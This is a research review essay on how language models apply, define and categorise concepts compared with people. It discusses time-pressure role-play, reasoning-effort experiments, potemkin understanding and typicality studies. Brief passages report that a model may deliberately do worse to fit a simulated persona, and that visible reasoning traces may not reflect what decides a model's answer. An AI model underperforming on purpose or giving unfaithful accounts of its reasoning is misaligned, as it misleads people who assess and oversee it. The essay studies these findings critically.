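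None of this undermines the general conclusion that a model can apply a concept competently without applying it as people do. The earlier example of people who skim past the word "barefoot" is enough to show this, because a competent model would not make their mistake. It is uncertain whether Study 2A found a real instance. GPT-4o and Llama are candidates because the reminder did not affect their answers, but text and purpose still did.

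### Applying a concept and simulating someone who applies it

When a prompt casts a model as a participant with four seconds to answer, the model's task may be to judge whether Tom broke the rule or to give the answer that a hurried participant would give. Copying the human shift is correct only in the second case. Some of the system prompts in these experiments tell the model that it is a participant in a study, and both reminders address it as "you".

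*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) recommends describing what chatbots do as role-play, so that people can use ordinary psychological words without crediting the model with human characteristics it lacks. A model could then play a hurried participant without being hurried, much as a sober actor can play a drunk. According to *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, a prompt sets up an agent for the model to simulate, and the model may do worse at a task to fit that agent. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) suggests saying instead that models can simulate entities with various cognitive abilities. On that description, a bad answer given in character is evidence of the character's abilities rather than the limit of the model's.

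It isn't always clear whether a model is in character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B often took on a human persona as soon as a prompt suggested one. When someone asked whether it was a language model, it once replied that it was, but that it was "also an engineer". A one-token rating contains no such statement, so a researcher can't tell from the rating which of the two tasks the model performed.

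She can find out by using a separate prompt for each task. One would tell the model that the user has four seconds and ask whether Tom broke the rule. The other would ask what most people would answer if they had four seconds. If only the prediction about other people changes, the model can both apply the concept steadily and describe how people apply it under pressure. If both answers change, the description of the user has affected the model's own judgement of Tom. This is a version of the earlier distinction between using a concept directly and reporting how others use it. Without such a test, any mistake that people also make could be excused as role-play.

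In many practical settings, role-play also can't excuse a model whose answers change under time pressure. A clerk who asks a model about a statute and adds that she needs the answer in a minute hasn't asked it to play anyone, so if its reading of the statute changes, that is an error. But a psychologist who wants to know how a time limit will affect a survey would object if the model ignored the limit.

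A model could show the human pattern without simulation. It might have learned from published research that hurried people are less literal. Or it might have learned that words like "reflect" tend to occur near careful, literal readings, without representing a participant. Verdicts under the two reminders don't distinguish between these explanations.

The same difficulty arises for other human effects. In a classic memory test, people study a list of related words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and later think they saw "sleep", which wasn't there. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make similar mistakes when recognising words from a list, although they recall the list almost perfectly. These mistakes are therefore unlikely to come from faded memory. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, attributes people's reasoning biases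 to mental shortcuts, limited resources and context, and models' biases to their training data and architecture.

Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes conflict with each other or with their actions, is a more disputed example. It often leads people to change an attitude. Some researchers claimed to find an analogue of it in GPT-4o. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reply that the results can be explained without cognition or dissonance. They also point out that any effect in a model can be explained as an effect of the text in its input. This is true of both the time reminders and the muddy shoes, so it doesn't help to say that a reminder "merely" influenced the next token. Competence depends on whether the concept calls for that influence.

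### Reasoning effort as a counterpart of time

Study 3 dropped the sentences about time and varied how much the models could reason before they answered. Nunes and colleagues used five reasoning models available by early July 2026: GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. They ran every model 60 times each at low, medium and high effort, with eight cases per run, for 480 judgements per model at each level. They then discarded 24 runs with unusable answers, 20 of them from GPT-OSS.

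Text and purpose affected every model's verdicts. Effort had no detectable effect on GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-OSS found more violations at low effort than at medium or high. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the text less weight as effort rose, from 0.792 to 0.764 to 0.691. Having to wait had the opposite effect on people. It raised the weight they gave the text to 0.657, close to Sonnet's weight at high effort.

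Nunes and colleagues think that people who have mastered the concept of a rule apply it fluently, without working through a series of steps. They think the lack of change in most of the models suggests that those models do the same. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it might seem from five models and three levels. The experiment detected a drop of 0.10 in Sonnet's weight for text, so it would probably have detected a shift as large as the human one (0.18), but it could easily have missed a change of 0.04.

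It is also uncertain how much extra reasoning took place. In a small follow-up, Sonnet produced a reasoning trace, the visible record of its intermediate steps, in only 3 of 24 responses at high effort. If the setting often failed to produce reasoning, stable verdicts show little about what reasoning would do. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models may also reason at length about trivial questions, and that some keep reasoning after an instruction to answer directly. Researchers therefore need to report how many tokens a model wrote as well as which setting they chose.

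The traces that did appear mostly contained arguments based on the rule's text, even in cases that violated only its purpose, and few mentioned the purpose. Yet purpose clearly affected the verdicts. The sample was small, but it suggests that the reasons in a trace may not be the ones that decide the rating.

Even if effort settings worked perfectly, more reasoning for a model might not correspond to more time for a person. If a delay works by letting people suppress a moral reaction, a few seconds may be enough, and another minute might change nothing. Study 3 compared some reasoning with more reasoning, whereas the human experiment compared almost no time with enough time. Comparing a one-token answer with an answer after a chain of thought would match the human experiment more closely.

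*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) likened chain of thought to slow, deliberate thinking in people, and tested models on trick questions that have a tempting wrong answer. Chain of thought helped the models avoid the wrong answers, but the early ChatGPT models could often do without it, solving a great majority of the questions even when prompted for the shortest possible answer.

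More recent results show that the likeness depends on the task. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six tasks in which deliberation makes people worse, and found that chain of thought made models significantly worse at three of them. These included classifying things by patterns that have exceptions. A ban on dogs that exempts guide dogs looks rather like such a pattern, so it isn't obvious that more reasoning should improve a model's verdicts on rules. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can work out what other people believe, and found that longer reasoning was associated with failure and that limiting reasoning tokens helped.

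Extra tokens do not always affect a model the way extra seconds affect a person. To test whether they do when the task is applying rules, a researcher could give one model the same cases with no reasoning, with a short chain of thought and with a long one, counting the tokens each time. The researcher could also give people the same cases for four seconds, fifteen seconds and several minutes, keeping the text in view throughout, to see whether their verdicts stop changing after the first delay.

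## Defining a concept and applying it

A researcher can also ask a model to define a concept rather than judge a case. Language models are very good at this, and we normally expect a person who can define a concept clearly to be able to apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that we can't expect the same of models. In their first example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete the third line of a verse whose first line ended in "out", and chose "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

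### Why short exams work for people

Teachers can't test a student's understanding of haiku on every possible poem, so they ask a few questions and infer the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues think this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. For example, a student who believes the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku he writes.

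Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each string in *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have, and *F*ₗ is the set that language models might have. A keystone is a minimal set of strings *S* such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* equals *f*\*.

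Suppose people only ever interpret "haiku" in these four ways.

| What the person counts as a haiku | Poem A: 5-7-5 syllables, about a tax return | Poem B: 5-8-5 syllables, about a frog |
|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 syllables (correct) | yes | no |
| 5-8-5 syllables | no | yes |
| any poem of three lines | yes | yes |
| 5-7-5 syllables, and about nature | no | no |

The definition in the paper mentions only lines and syllables, though purists may prefer the last row. Only a person with the correct interpretation gets both poems right, so the two poems together form a keystone. Neither is enough alone, since a person who accepts any three lines still gets poem A right, and one who insists on nature still gets poem B right. Asking for the definition is an attractive keystone because one correct answer rules out all three mistakes.

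The exam is this short only because the table has four rows. A model that counted tokens instead of syllables might accept poem A and reject poem B by luck, then misjudge many other poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. The model's interpretation agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone but differs elsewhere. Any finite set of verdicts fits many possible concepts, and keystones exist for people only because people don't hold most of those concepts.

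Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are a valid test of models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ. This condition is sufficient but stronger than necessary. If *F*ₗ is only a subset of *F*ₕ, every misinterpretation a model could have is one that people could also have, so the keystone already rules it out. For example, the exam in the table would still be valid for a model that never misinterpreted haikus as having to be about nature. A keystone is invalid for models only if some model could pass it with a wrong interpretation, so it can still be valid when models have misunderstandings that no person has, as long as it rules those out too.

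The framework also assumes that there is one correct interpretation. This is reasonable for haikus but not for Ana's rule, because people who go by the rule's text, its purpose, both or either would each choose a different *f*\*.

### Thirty-two concepts

To find out how often models define a concept correctly and then misapply it, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2024 or early 2025. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers graded 94.2% of the 224 definitions as correct. They treated a correct definition as the keystone and then set three kinds of task:

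- Classifying: the model decides whether a ready-made example is an instance of the concept.
- Generating: the model writes an instance that meets extra constraints, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
- Editing: the model changes an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance. It might have to fill in the missing part of a haiku.

The potemkin rate is based on the share of wrong answers about concepts that the model had defined correctly. Overall it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Classifying had the highest rate but the smallest share of wrong answers, because the researchers doubled its rate so that guessing on the yes-or-no questions would score 1 rather than 0.5. About 27.5% of the classifying answers were wrong, compared with 40% for generating and editing, whose rates were not doubled.

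The doubling has caused some confusion. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, reasonably says that it makes the results harder to read, but then halves all three columns and reports error rates of only 20% for generating and editing. The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, which can't be an average of the seven models' rates because the lowest is 0.47.

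The results for each of the three domains are more informative than the overall rates. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, averaged across the seven models, with the doubling removed.

| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

Models were much better at recognising examples than at producing them in game theory, but the reverse was true for psychological biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, made no mistakes in generating or editing examples of biases but got 31% of the classifications wrong. A single gap between knowing a definition and using it wouldn't produce such different patterns.

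### How people would have done

Mancoridis and colleagues say that the models' combinations of right and wrong answers don't fit any human interpretation of the concept. This is a claim about people, but they didn't give people the tasks. One objection, raised in the LessWrong post, is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and other people can give examples of a concept they can't define.

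Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that we might not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until we have seen her use it a few times. In the conference version of their paper, they say that someone who understands haikus can define one and give a few examples. But their benchmark counts the definition alone as the keystone, so it may report potemkin understanding in a model that would have failed a test that also required a few correct uses of the concept.

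They answer this with a simulation in which the keystone also includes some classification questions. A model that passes counts as having understood the concept if it then answers ten more questions correctly. Lengthening the keystone improved the results only modestly. But someone who is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all ten correctly only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the simulation can't easily distinguish a misunderstanding from an occasional slip.

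The researchers also deny that the tasks are too hard for people, and give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Some of the examples are convincing, but the researchers chose them to make this point, so they don't show how many of the models' mistakes were like this.

### Labels and execution

To test whether models recognise psychological biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one, a young man worries because his girlfriend is secretive and turns her phone away from him. Psychologists hired through a freelancing website had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people's motives are selfish. Three of them judged each question, and the majority decided the label. Three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so even debatable cases got a definite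 label. The same models could write clear examples of these biases, so many of their errors on the Reddit posts may be reasonable disagreements about borderline cases.

The labels for game theory are much more reliable because the definitions are mathematical and a program can check most answers. Models still misclassified 21% of the game theory examples, so bad labels can't explain all the errors.

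But the high error rate for generating examples in game theory may have little to do with the concepts, because prompts can add constraints that are hard to satisfy. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A model might have to produce a three-by-three table of payoffs with exactly four such outcomes and no repeated numbers. A student who knows what Pareto optimality is could still need several attempts. One possible constraint even seems impossible to meet. It requires a symmetric game with no number repeated across the two players' payoffs, but in a symmetric game each player's payoffs mirror the other's, so every number appears at least twice.

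Literary techniques raise a similar doubt, because haikus depend on syllables and sonnets on rhyme and metre, while a model processes tokens, which don't correspond neatly to sounds. GPT-4o's choice of "soft" looks like a failure of execution, since the model could tell that the word didn't rhyme when asked. The mistake is still strange, because a person would normally check the rhyme before answering. If GPT-4o rhymed better when it could draft and revise, that would be good evidence that it had the concept but executed it badly.

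Difficulty carrying out the task is a weaker explanation for classification errors, because the model doesn't have to produce an example. Still, checking whether fourteen lines are in iambic pentameter takes some work.

### Models marking their own answers

Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables is wrong but consistent if he writes one that way and then accepts it as a haiku. To test models for this consistency, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether each text was an instance. On average, the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, which the paper doubles to give an incoherence score of 0.22. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself in only 1.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 32%. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more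 often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

An inconsistent model strictly has no interpretation in the paper's sense, because a function can't assign the same poem both 1 and 0. But a model also counts as incoherent if it writes a bad slant rhyme and then correctly rejects it, which may again be a failure of execution.

Incoherence also doesn't explain all the models' errors. DeepSeek-R1's answers about psychological biases never contradicted each other, yet 41% of its classifications differed from the psychologists' labels. Either it consistently used different boundaries for these biases than the psychologists did, or the Reddit posts were much less clear than its own examples.

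The researchers also devised an automated test that doesn't need human labels. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.
2. If the answer is right, the model writes five new questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each new question, and also writes a version of the answer with a subtle error.
4. In separate queries, the same model grades both versions. It should accept the first and reject the second.

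The score, again doubled, was 0.62, so about 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, but the test misses any wrong answer that the model accepts.

But this is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every such mistake comes from misunderstanding the concept. In the paper's example, Claude knew that people who share great-grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly called them third cousins, and disagreed with that answer when grading it. Many people who know what a cousin is would also lose count of the generations. The test also penalises a model for correctly accepting an answer if the model failed to insert a real error in step 3.

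According to the LessWrong post, reasoning models make the results even harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 was more coherent than DeepSeek-V3 (0.04 against 0.13) but did worse on the automated test (0.50 against 0.38; lower is better on both), so the two procedures evidently measure different things.

### Newer models and unfamiliar rules

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) is the closest follow-up on 2026 models. It applies the same design to visual puzzles instead of the 32 concepts, and tests five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The model defines the rule by writing a program that carries it out. It also judges whether new pairs follow the rule, produces a pair, repairs a faulty one, and works backwards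 from a second grid to a possible first one. Programs check all the answers, which leaves less room for dispute about labels, although the example pairs sometimes fit more than one rule.

Definitions were easy for models in the earlier study, but here defining the rule was among the hardest tasks. On 400 published puzzles, the models wrote a correct program only 57% to 79% of the time. A model's training data presumably contains the definition of a haiku many times, but the model has to work out an unfamiliar rule before it can state it. The 94.2% in the earlier study may therefore partly measure recall. If so, a definition is a poor keystone for models, whatever their other abilities.

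We can calculate something close to a potemkin rate from Beger and colleagues' counts by taking the percentage of wrong answers in cases where the model's program had worked on the puzzle's original examples.

| | Judging pairs | Producing a pair | Working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 published puzzles | 7 | 16 | 10 |
| 50 puzzles written for the study | 19 | 40 | 30 |

The published puzzles may have been in the models' training data, so the first row is probably too favourable. The second row is based on far fewer answers, only 128 for each of the last two tasks. The two rows test such different concepts that they don't show whether models have improved since the earlier study. But the second row shows that recent models can often state a new rule correctly and then fail to use it.

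Beger and colleagues conclude that models frequently contradict rules they have correctly written down. They point out that when a model answered wrongly on the published puzzles, its program's output matched that answer only 21.1% of the time. But a correct program's output can't match a wrong verdict on a pair of grids, so the low figure mostly confirms that the programs were correct. The error rates in the table are better evidence of how often models contradict their own rules.

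Much of this may be ordinary inconsistency rather than a specific gap between defining a concept and applying it. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed, it failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given the same task five times. Without the task of producing a pair, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. Removing the thinking budget had a larger effect, lowering Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on every task by 9.5 to 22.7 percentage points.

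This study has no proper human baseline either. The team kept the new puzzles that at least one member could solve, but nobody measured how often people who state a rule correctly then misapply it.

### The Counterexample Game

Most everyday concepts, unlike the haiku, have no definition that a model can recite. Since Plato, philosophers have looked for definitions by proposing one, finding a counterexample and repairing the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do the same. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition for each of 20 concepts, 10 nouns such as "friend" and 10 verbs such as "to lie". One instance of a model then described a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the process repeated.

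In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts for 10 rounds. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. A counterexample is valid if the definition includes something that isn't an instance of the concept or excludes something that is. For example, when the definition of a game was "an activity done for fun", one model described a professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. Everyone who judged this case agreed that poker is still a game.

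The two authors, three philosophy graduate students and Opus each judged 60 of the counterexamples that Opus had produced. The people accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. Individual people disagreed with Opus in 108 of 300 judgments, and in 96 of those cases Opus had accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. Opus usually accepted the counterexamples that a person accepted, but it also accepted almost half of those that a person rejected.

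To measure agreement, Drucker and Mahowald use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Opus and individual people agreed on 64% of the verdicts. If Opus accepted a random 60% of items and people accepted a random 32%, both would accept 19.2% (0.60 × 0.32) and both would reject 27.2% (0.40 × 0.68), so they would agree 46.4% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.64 − 0.464)/(1 − 0.464), or about 0.33.

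Opus agreed with individual human judges about as well as they agreed with each other. Its kappa with individual judges averaged 0.33 and ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, while kappa between pairs of judges averaged 0.27 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. Opus's kappa with the judges' majority verdict was 0.42, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.59, but comparing this with the agreement between pairs isn't quite fair, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's.

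Opus was fairly good at telling which counterexamples people would find better, but it had a much lower standard for accepting them. It accepted nearly twice as many as people did, so its average kappa with people could not have been much higher than 0.48 even if it had accepted every counterexample that they accepted.

### Whether make-believe is a game

One disagreement was about children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which a model had offered as a counterexample to a later definition of a game. Four of the five people rejected the counterexample because they didn't think make-believe without rules is a game. The fifth thought it could plausibly be called one. Opus accepted the counterexample on the grounds that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all count make-believe as a type of game.

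Here Opus applied the concept more broadly than most of the human judges did. Drucker and Mahowald report that people tended to give a brief, intuitive verdict, while Opus quoted clauses from the definition and sometimes cited authorities. This resembles deference to experts, though the game theorists it cited study strategic choices, not make-believe.

It isn't clear that Opus was wrong. The human judges were academics with a professional interest in definitions, and many parents would say that their children are playing a game of make-believe. Ordinary speakers might have agreed with the model. This one case also can't show that Opus generally applies concepts more broadly than people do, because it was lenient about counterexamples of every kind. Judging a counterexample means deciding both whether the case falls under the concept and whether the definition already deals with it. The comments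 on make-believe show that people and Opus disagreed about the concept itself, but in other cases they may have disagreed only about how to read the definition.

Repeating the cycle didn't improve the definitions. Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its ratings of conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of counterexamples that Opus considered valid fell from 48% to 9%, so most later repairs addressed problems that didn't exist, usually by adding exceptions. Showing the models all the earlier rounds didn't help. These figures all depend on Opus, and people would probably have accepted fewer counterexamples.

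Nobody has run the same 50 rounds with people, whose definitions might also have turned into lists of exceptions. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that "game" has no traditional definition, because games share only overlapping resemblances. If he was right, failing to define "game" is no evidence that a person or a model lacks the concept. A definition can then serve as a keystone only for concepts that have such a definition, like the haiku, and researchers have to rely on judgments about particular cases for a concept like "game".

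## Category membership, typicality and similarity in everyday words

Few everyday words have a definition as precise as that of "haiku", so psychologists study concepts such as birds, furniture and justice by asking people about examples. Researchers have given language models the same tasks, or looked for the same patterns in the models' internal vectors. They disagree about whether models organise concepts as people do, largely because they measured different things.

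### Three kinds of judgement

A penguin is a bird, but hardly anyone would pick it as a good example of one. Category membership concerns whether something is a bird, and typicality concerns how good an example of a bird it is. Similarity is a relation between two things, such as a penguin and a seal, and people can judge it without categorizing either one.

Judgements of category membership, typicality and similarity can conflict. A penguin may look more like a seal than like a hummingbird, but it belongs in a category with the hummingbird. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose experiments in the 1970s made typicality a standard topic, included bats in a ranking of birds. They ranked as atypical, although bats aren't birds. A low typicality rating can therefore mean either that something is a poor example of a category or that it isn't a member.

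Membership bears most directly on competence. A zoologist who thought penguins and robins equally good examples of birds could still sort every bird correctly, so a model that doesn't capture typicality is mainly less human-like, not less competent. But typicality still matters for understanding. Someone who hears of a bird on the windowsill should expect something like a robin. A model that predicted a penguin would interpret ordinary speech poorly, even if it never misclassified an animal.

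### Fifteen reptiles and fifteen tools

If people have a stable idea of how similar a cobra is to a gecko, it should show up however a researcher asks about it. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this on 30 things, half of them reptiles and amphibians and half of them tools. They compared three sets of human data:

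- Belgian students had listed features of each thing in Dutch, and four raters had checked which features each thing had. Things with many features in common counted as similar.
- Eighteen Americans saw a word and chose which of two others was closer to it in meaning, 200 times each.
- Ten Americans rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs from 1 to 7.

The researchers turned each set of answers into a map in which similar things lie close together. To compare two maps, they rotated and rescaled one to fit the other as closely as possible, then calculated how much of the variation in distances they shared. The maps from features and choices shared 96%, those from features and ratings 84%, and those from choices and ratings 72%. This is high agreement for data that differ in task, language and country.

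They then gave the three tasks to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The table shows the percentage of the variation in each human map that GPT-3's maps captured.

| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89 | 78 | 89 |
| Choices | 82 | 80 | 69 |
| Ratings | 32 | 14 | 51 |

GPT-3's maps from different tasks agreed with each other less than people's did. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a language model may have no stable conceptual "core", because it computes each word's meaning from the surrounding text, which changes with the task.

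The table supports a milder conclusion. GPT-3's features and choices both match people's fairly well, and they share 72% of their variation with each other, as much as the least similar pair of human maps. Only its ratings match badly. GPT-3 may have had a reasonably stable idea of which things are similar but been poor at expressing it as a number from 1 to 7, which would be a performance factor. Suresh and colleagues also had some models reason step by step, which brought the models' maps closer to people's. But it improved the agreement among a model's own maps for only some models, and never to nearly the level found in people, so difficulty with the task may not be the whole explanation.

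The high human figures also depend on which things were compared. Of the 435 pairs, 225 consist of one reptile and one tool, so a map that only separated the reptiles from the tools would get many of the distances roughly right. Two of the human maps show little structure within either group. People can agree that a cobra is more like a gecko than a hammer without agreeing on whether it is more like a gecko than a toad.

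### Finding the odd one out

In THINGS, a much larger collection of human judgements, people see photographs of three objects and pick the one least like the other two, instead of giving numerical ratings. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), THINGS contains 4.7 million of these choices, made by 12,340 people and covering 1,854 objects.

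The third object matters because it supplies a context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, since both are food, but not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. With this many objects, each one appears in many different contexts, and a predictor can't do well just by distinguishing animals from tools.

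To predict which of three objects people will choose as the odd one out, researchers use a model's vectors to calculate the similarity of each pair, then pick the object outside the most similar pair. Guessing would be right a third of the time. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts the ceiling at about 68%, because people disagree with each other. The concept representations it derived from language models scored below this. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the people saw photographs, and someone may have grouped a tomato with a fire engine because both pictures were red.

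In 2025, Du and colleagues instead had models pick the odd one out of three objects, millions of times. They then worked out what dimensions could explain the choices. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and the objects formed groups much like those in the human data. This is good evidence that models and people divide up everyday objects in similar ways. They could still often disagree about particular trios, just as two people can both distinguish food from furniture but disagree about what a tomato most resembles.

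### Categories and typicality inside the model

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for categories and typicality in the internal vectors of more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose vectors are not accessible. Their human data came from two studies by Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, published between 1973 and 1978. Together the studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as "chair" in furniture and "orange" in fruit.

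The membership test used a standard procedure that sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups, keeping each vector as close as possible to the centre of its group. The groups were then scored on how well they matched the human categories, with 0 for the match expected by chance and 1 for a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors that models start from, before they take context into account, and about 0.55 in each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which equals or beats models a hundred times its size. Two programs from 2013 and 2014 that give each word a single fixed vector did about as well as recent models. Evidently, much of the information needed to group chairs with tables is available from which words appear near each other, and extracting it doesn't require a modern model.

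Shani and colleagues tested typicality by comparing the vector for each item with the vector for its category. If a model encodes typicality in this way, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The rank correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text by predicting the next token, as chatbots do. The layers that were best at separating the categories generally did worse on typicality.

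These correlations are low, but they concern only one place where a model might store typicality, the closeness between word vectors. That closeness partly reflects how the words occur in text, and writers may well have more reason to mention that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. A model could have learned that people consider robins more typical without placing "robin" closer to "bird". Shani and colleagues didn't ask the models how typical a robin is, so their results don't show what the models would have answered.

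Their most striking claim is that models compress concepts aggressively, while people keep categories that are inefficient but richer in meaning. They score a way of grouping *n* items by

*L* = *I* + β*D*.

Here *I* is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. If group *c* has *n*₍c₎ members, then

*I* = log₂ *n* − (1/*n*) Σ *n*₍c₎ log₂ *n*₍c₎.

For example, eight items in two groups of four give *I* = 3 − 2 = 1 bit. *D* is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. Shani and colleagues set the weight β to 1. A low score means the grouping is simple and its groups are tight. The groups found in the models' vectors consistently scored lower than the human categories.

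This result confirms that human categories aren't the tightest clusters in a model's vectors, but it is weak evidence that people and models follow different strategies. People's categories don't come with vectors, so *D* has to be calculated from the model's vectors for the human grouping too. The sorting procedure chooses groups to minimize *D* in those same vectors, while Rosch's categories were not designed to do so. The human grouping was therefore almost certain to have a higher *D* than a machine grouping with the same number of groups. Shani and colleagues also found no relation between a model's score on *L* and its results on MMLU, a set of exam questions, so a compact arrangement of vectors doesn't seem to make a model better or worse at answering them.

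### Smells, movements and feelings

People know a flower partly by its colour and smell. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked how much of this knowledge a model can pick up from language. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words on 18 dimensions, using the instructions given to people in two earlier surveys. Some dimensions concerned emotion or imagination, such as how pleasant a word is or how easy its meaning is to picture. Others concerned the senses and the body, such as how much people experience a thing by smell or with their feet.

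GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both agreed with people more closely on the non-bodily dimensions than on the sensory and motor ones. The median correlations were 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 on the former, and 0.35 and 0.57 on the latter. Both models exceeded 0.90 on pleasantness, but reached only 0.38 and 0.58 on how much people use their feet or legs. A journal version of the study followed in 2025. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) welcome its use of models to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through their senses.

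GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions most closely related to vision. Its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for how visual a thing is, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy it is to picture. Xu and colleagues tentatively connect this with the images in GPT-4's training, but OpenAI has published little about how the two models differ. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 did exceptionally badly on those two dimensions, so they had the most room to improve. Any model trained on text should have been able to learn that a table is easier to picture than freedom, so a correlation of 0.26 suggests that GPT-3.5 may not have understood what the scale meant.

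It is also unclear whether these ratings test competence. A model cannot smell, so when it rates how strongly it experiences flowers by smell, it can sensibly report only how people experience them. A person born without a sense of smell would be in the same position and might also give slightly odd ratings, but that would be no reason to doubt that she can tell flowers from weeds. The mismatch matters more to psychologists, who use such ratings to choose words for experiments. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a later study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance, so models can close part of the gap without having bodies.

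### What comes to mind for "justice"

People connect even abstract words with experience. Someone asked about justice may think of a courtroom or of her anger at an unfair punishment. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on such words. In the first experiment, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, ten times. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensory and bodily experience, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and associations between words.

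The models produced far more word associations than people did, and far fewer emotions and internal states. Chlapanis and colleagues also checked whether people and models used each category for the same nouns, by correlating how often it came up for each one. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, whereas two separate groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

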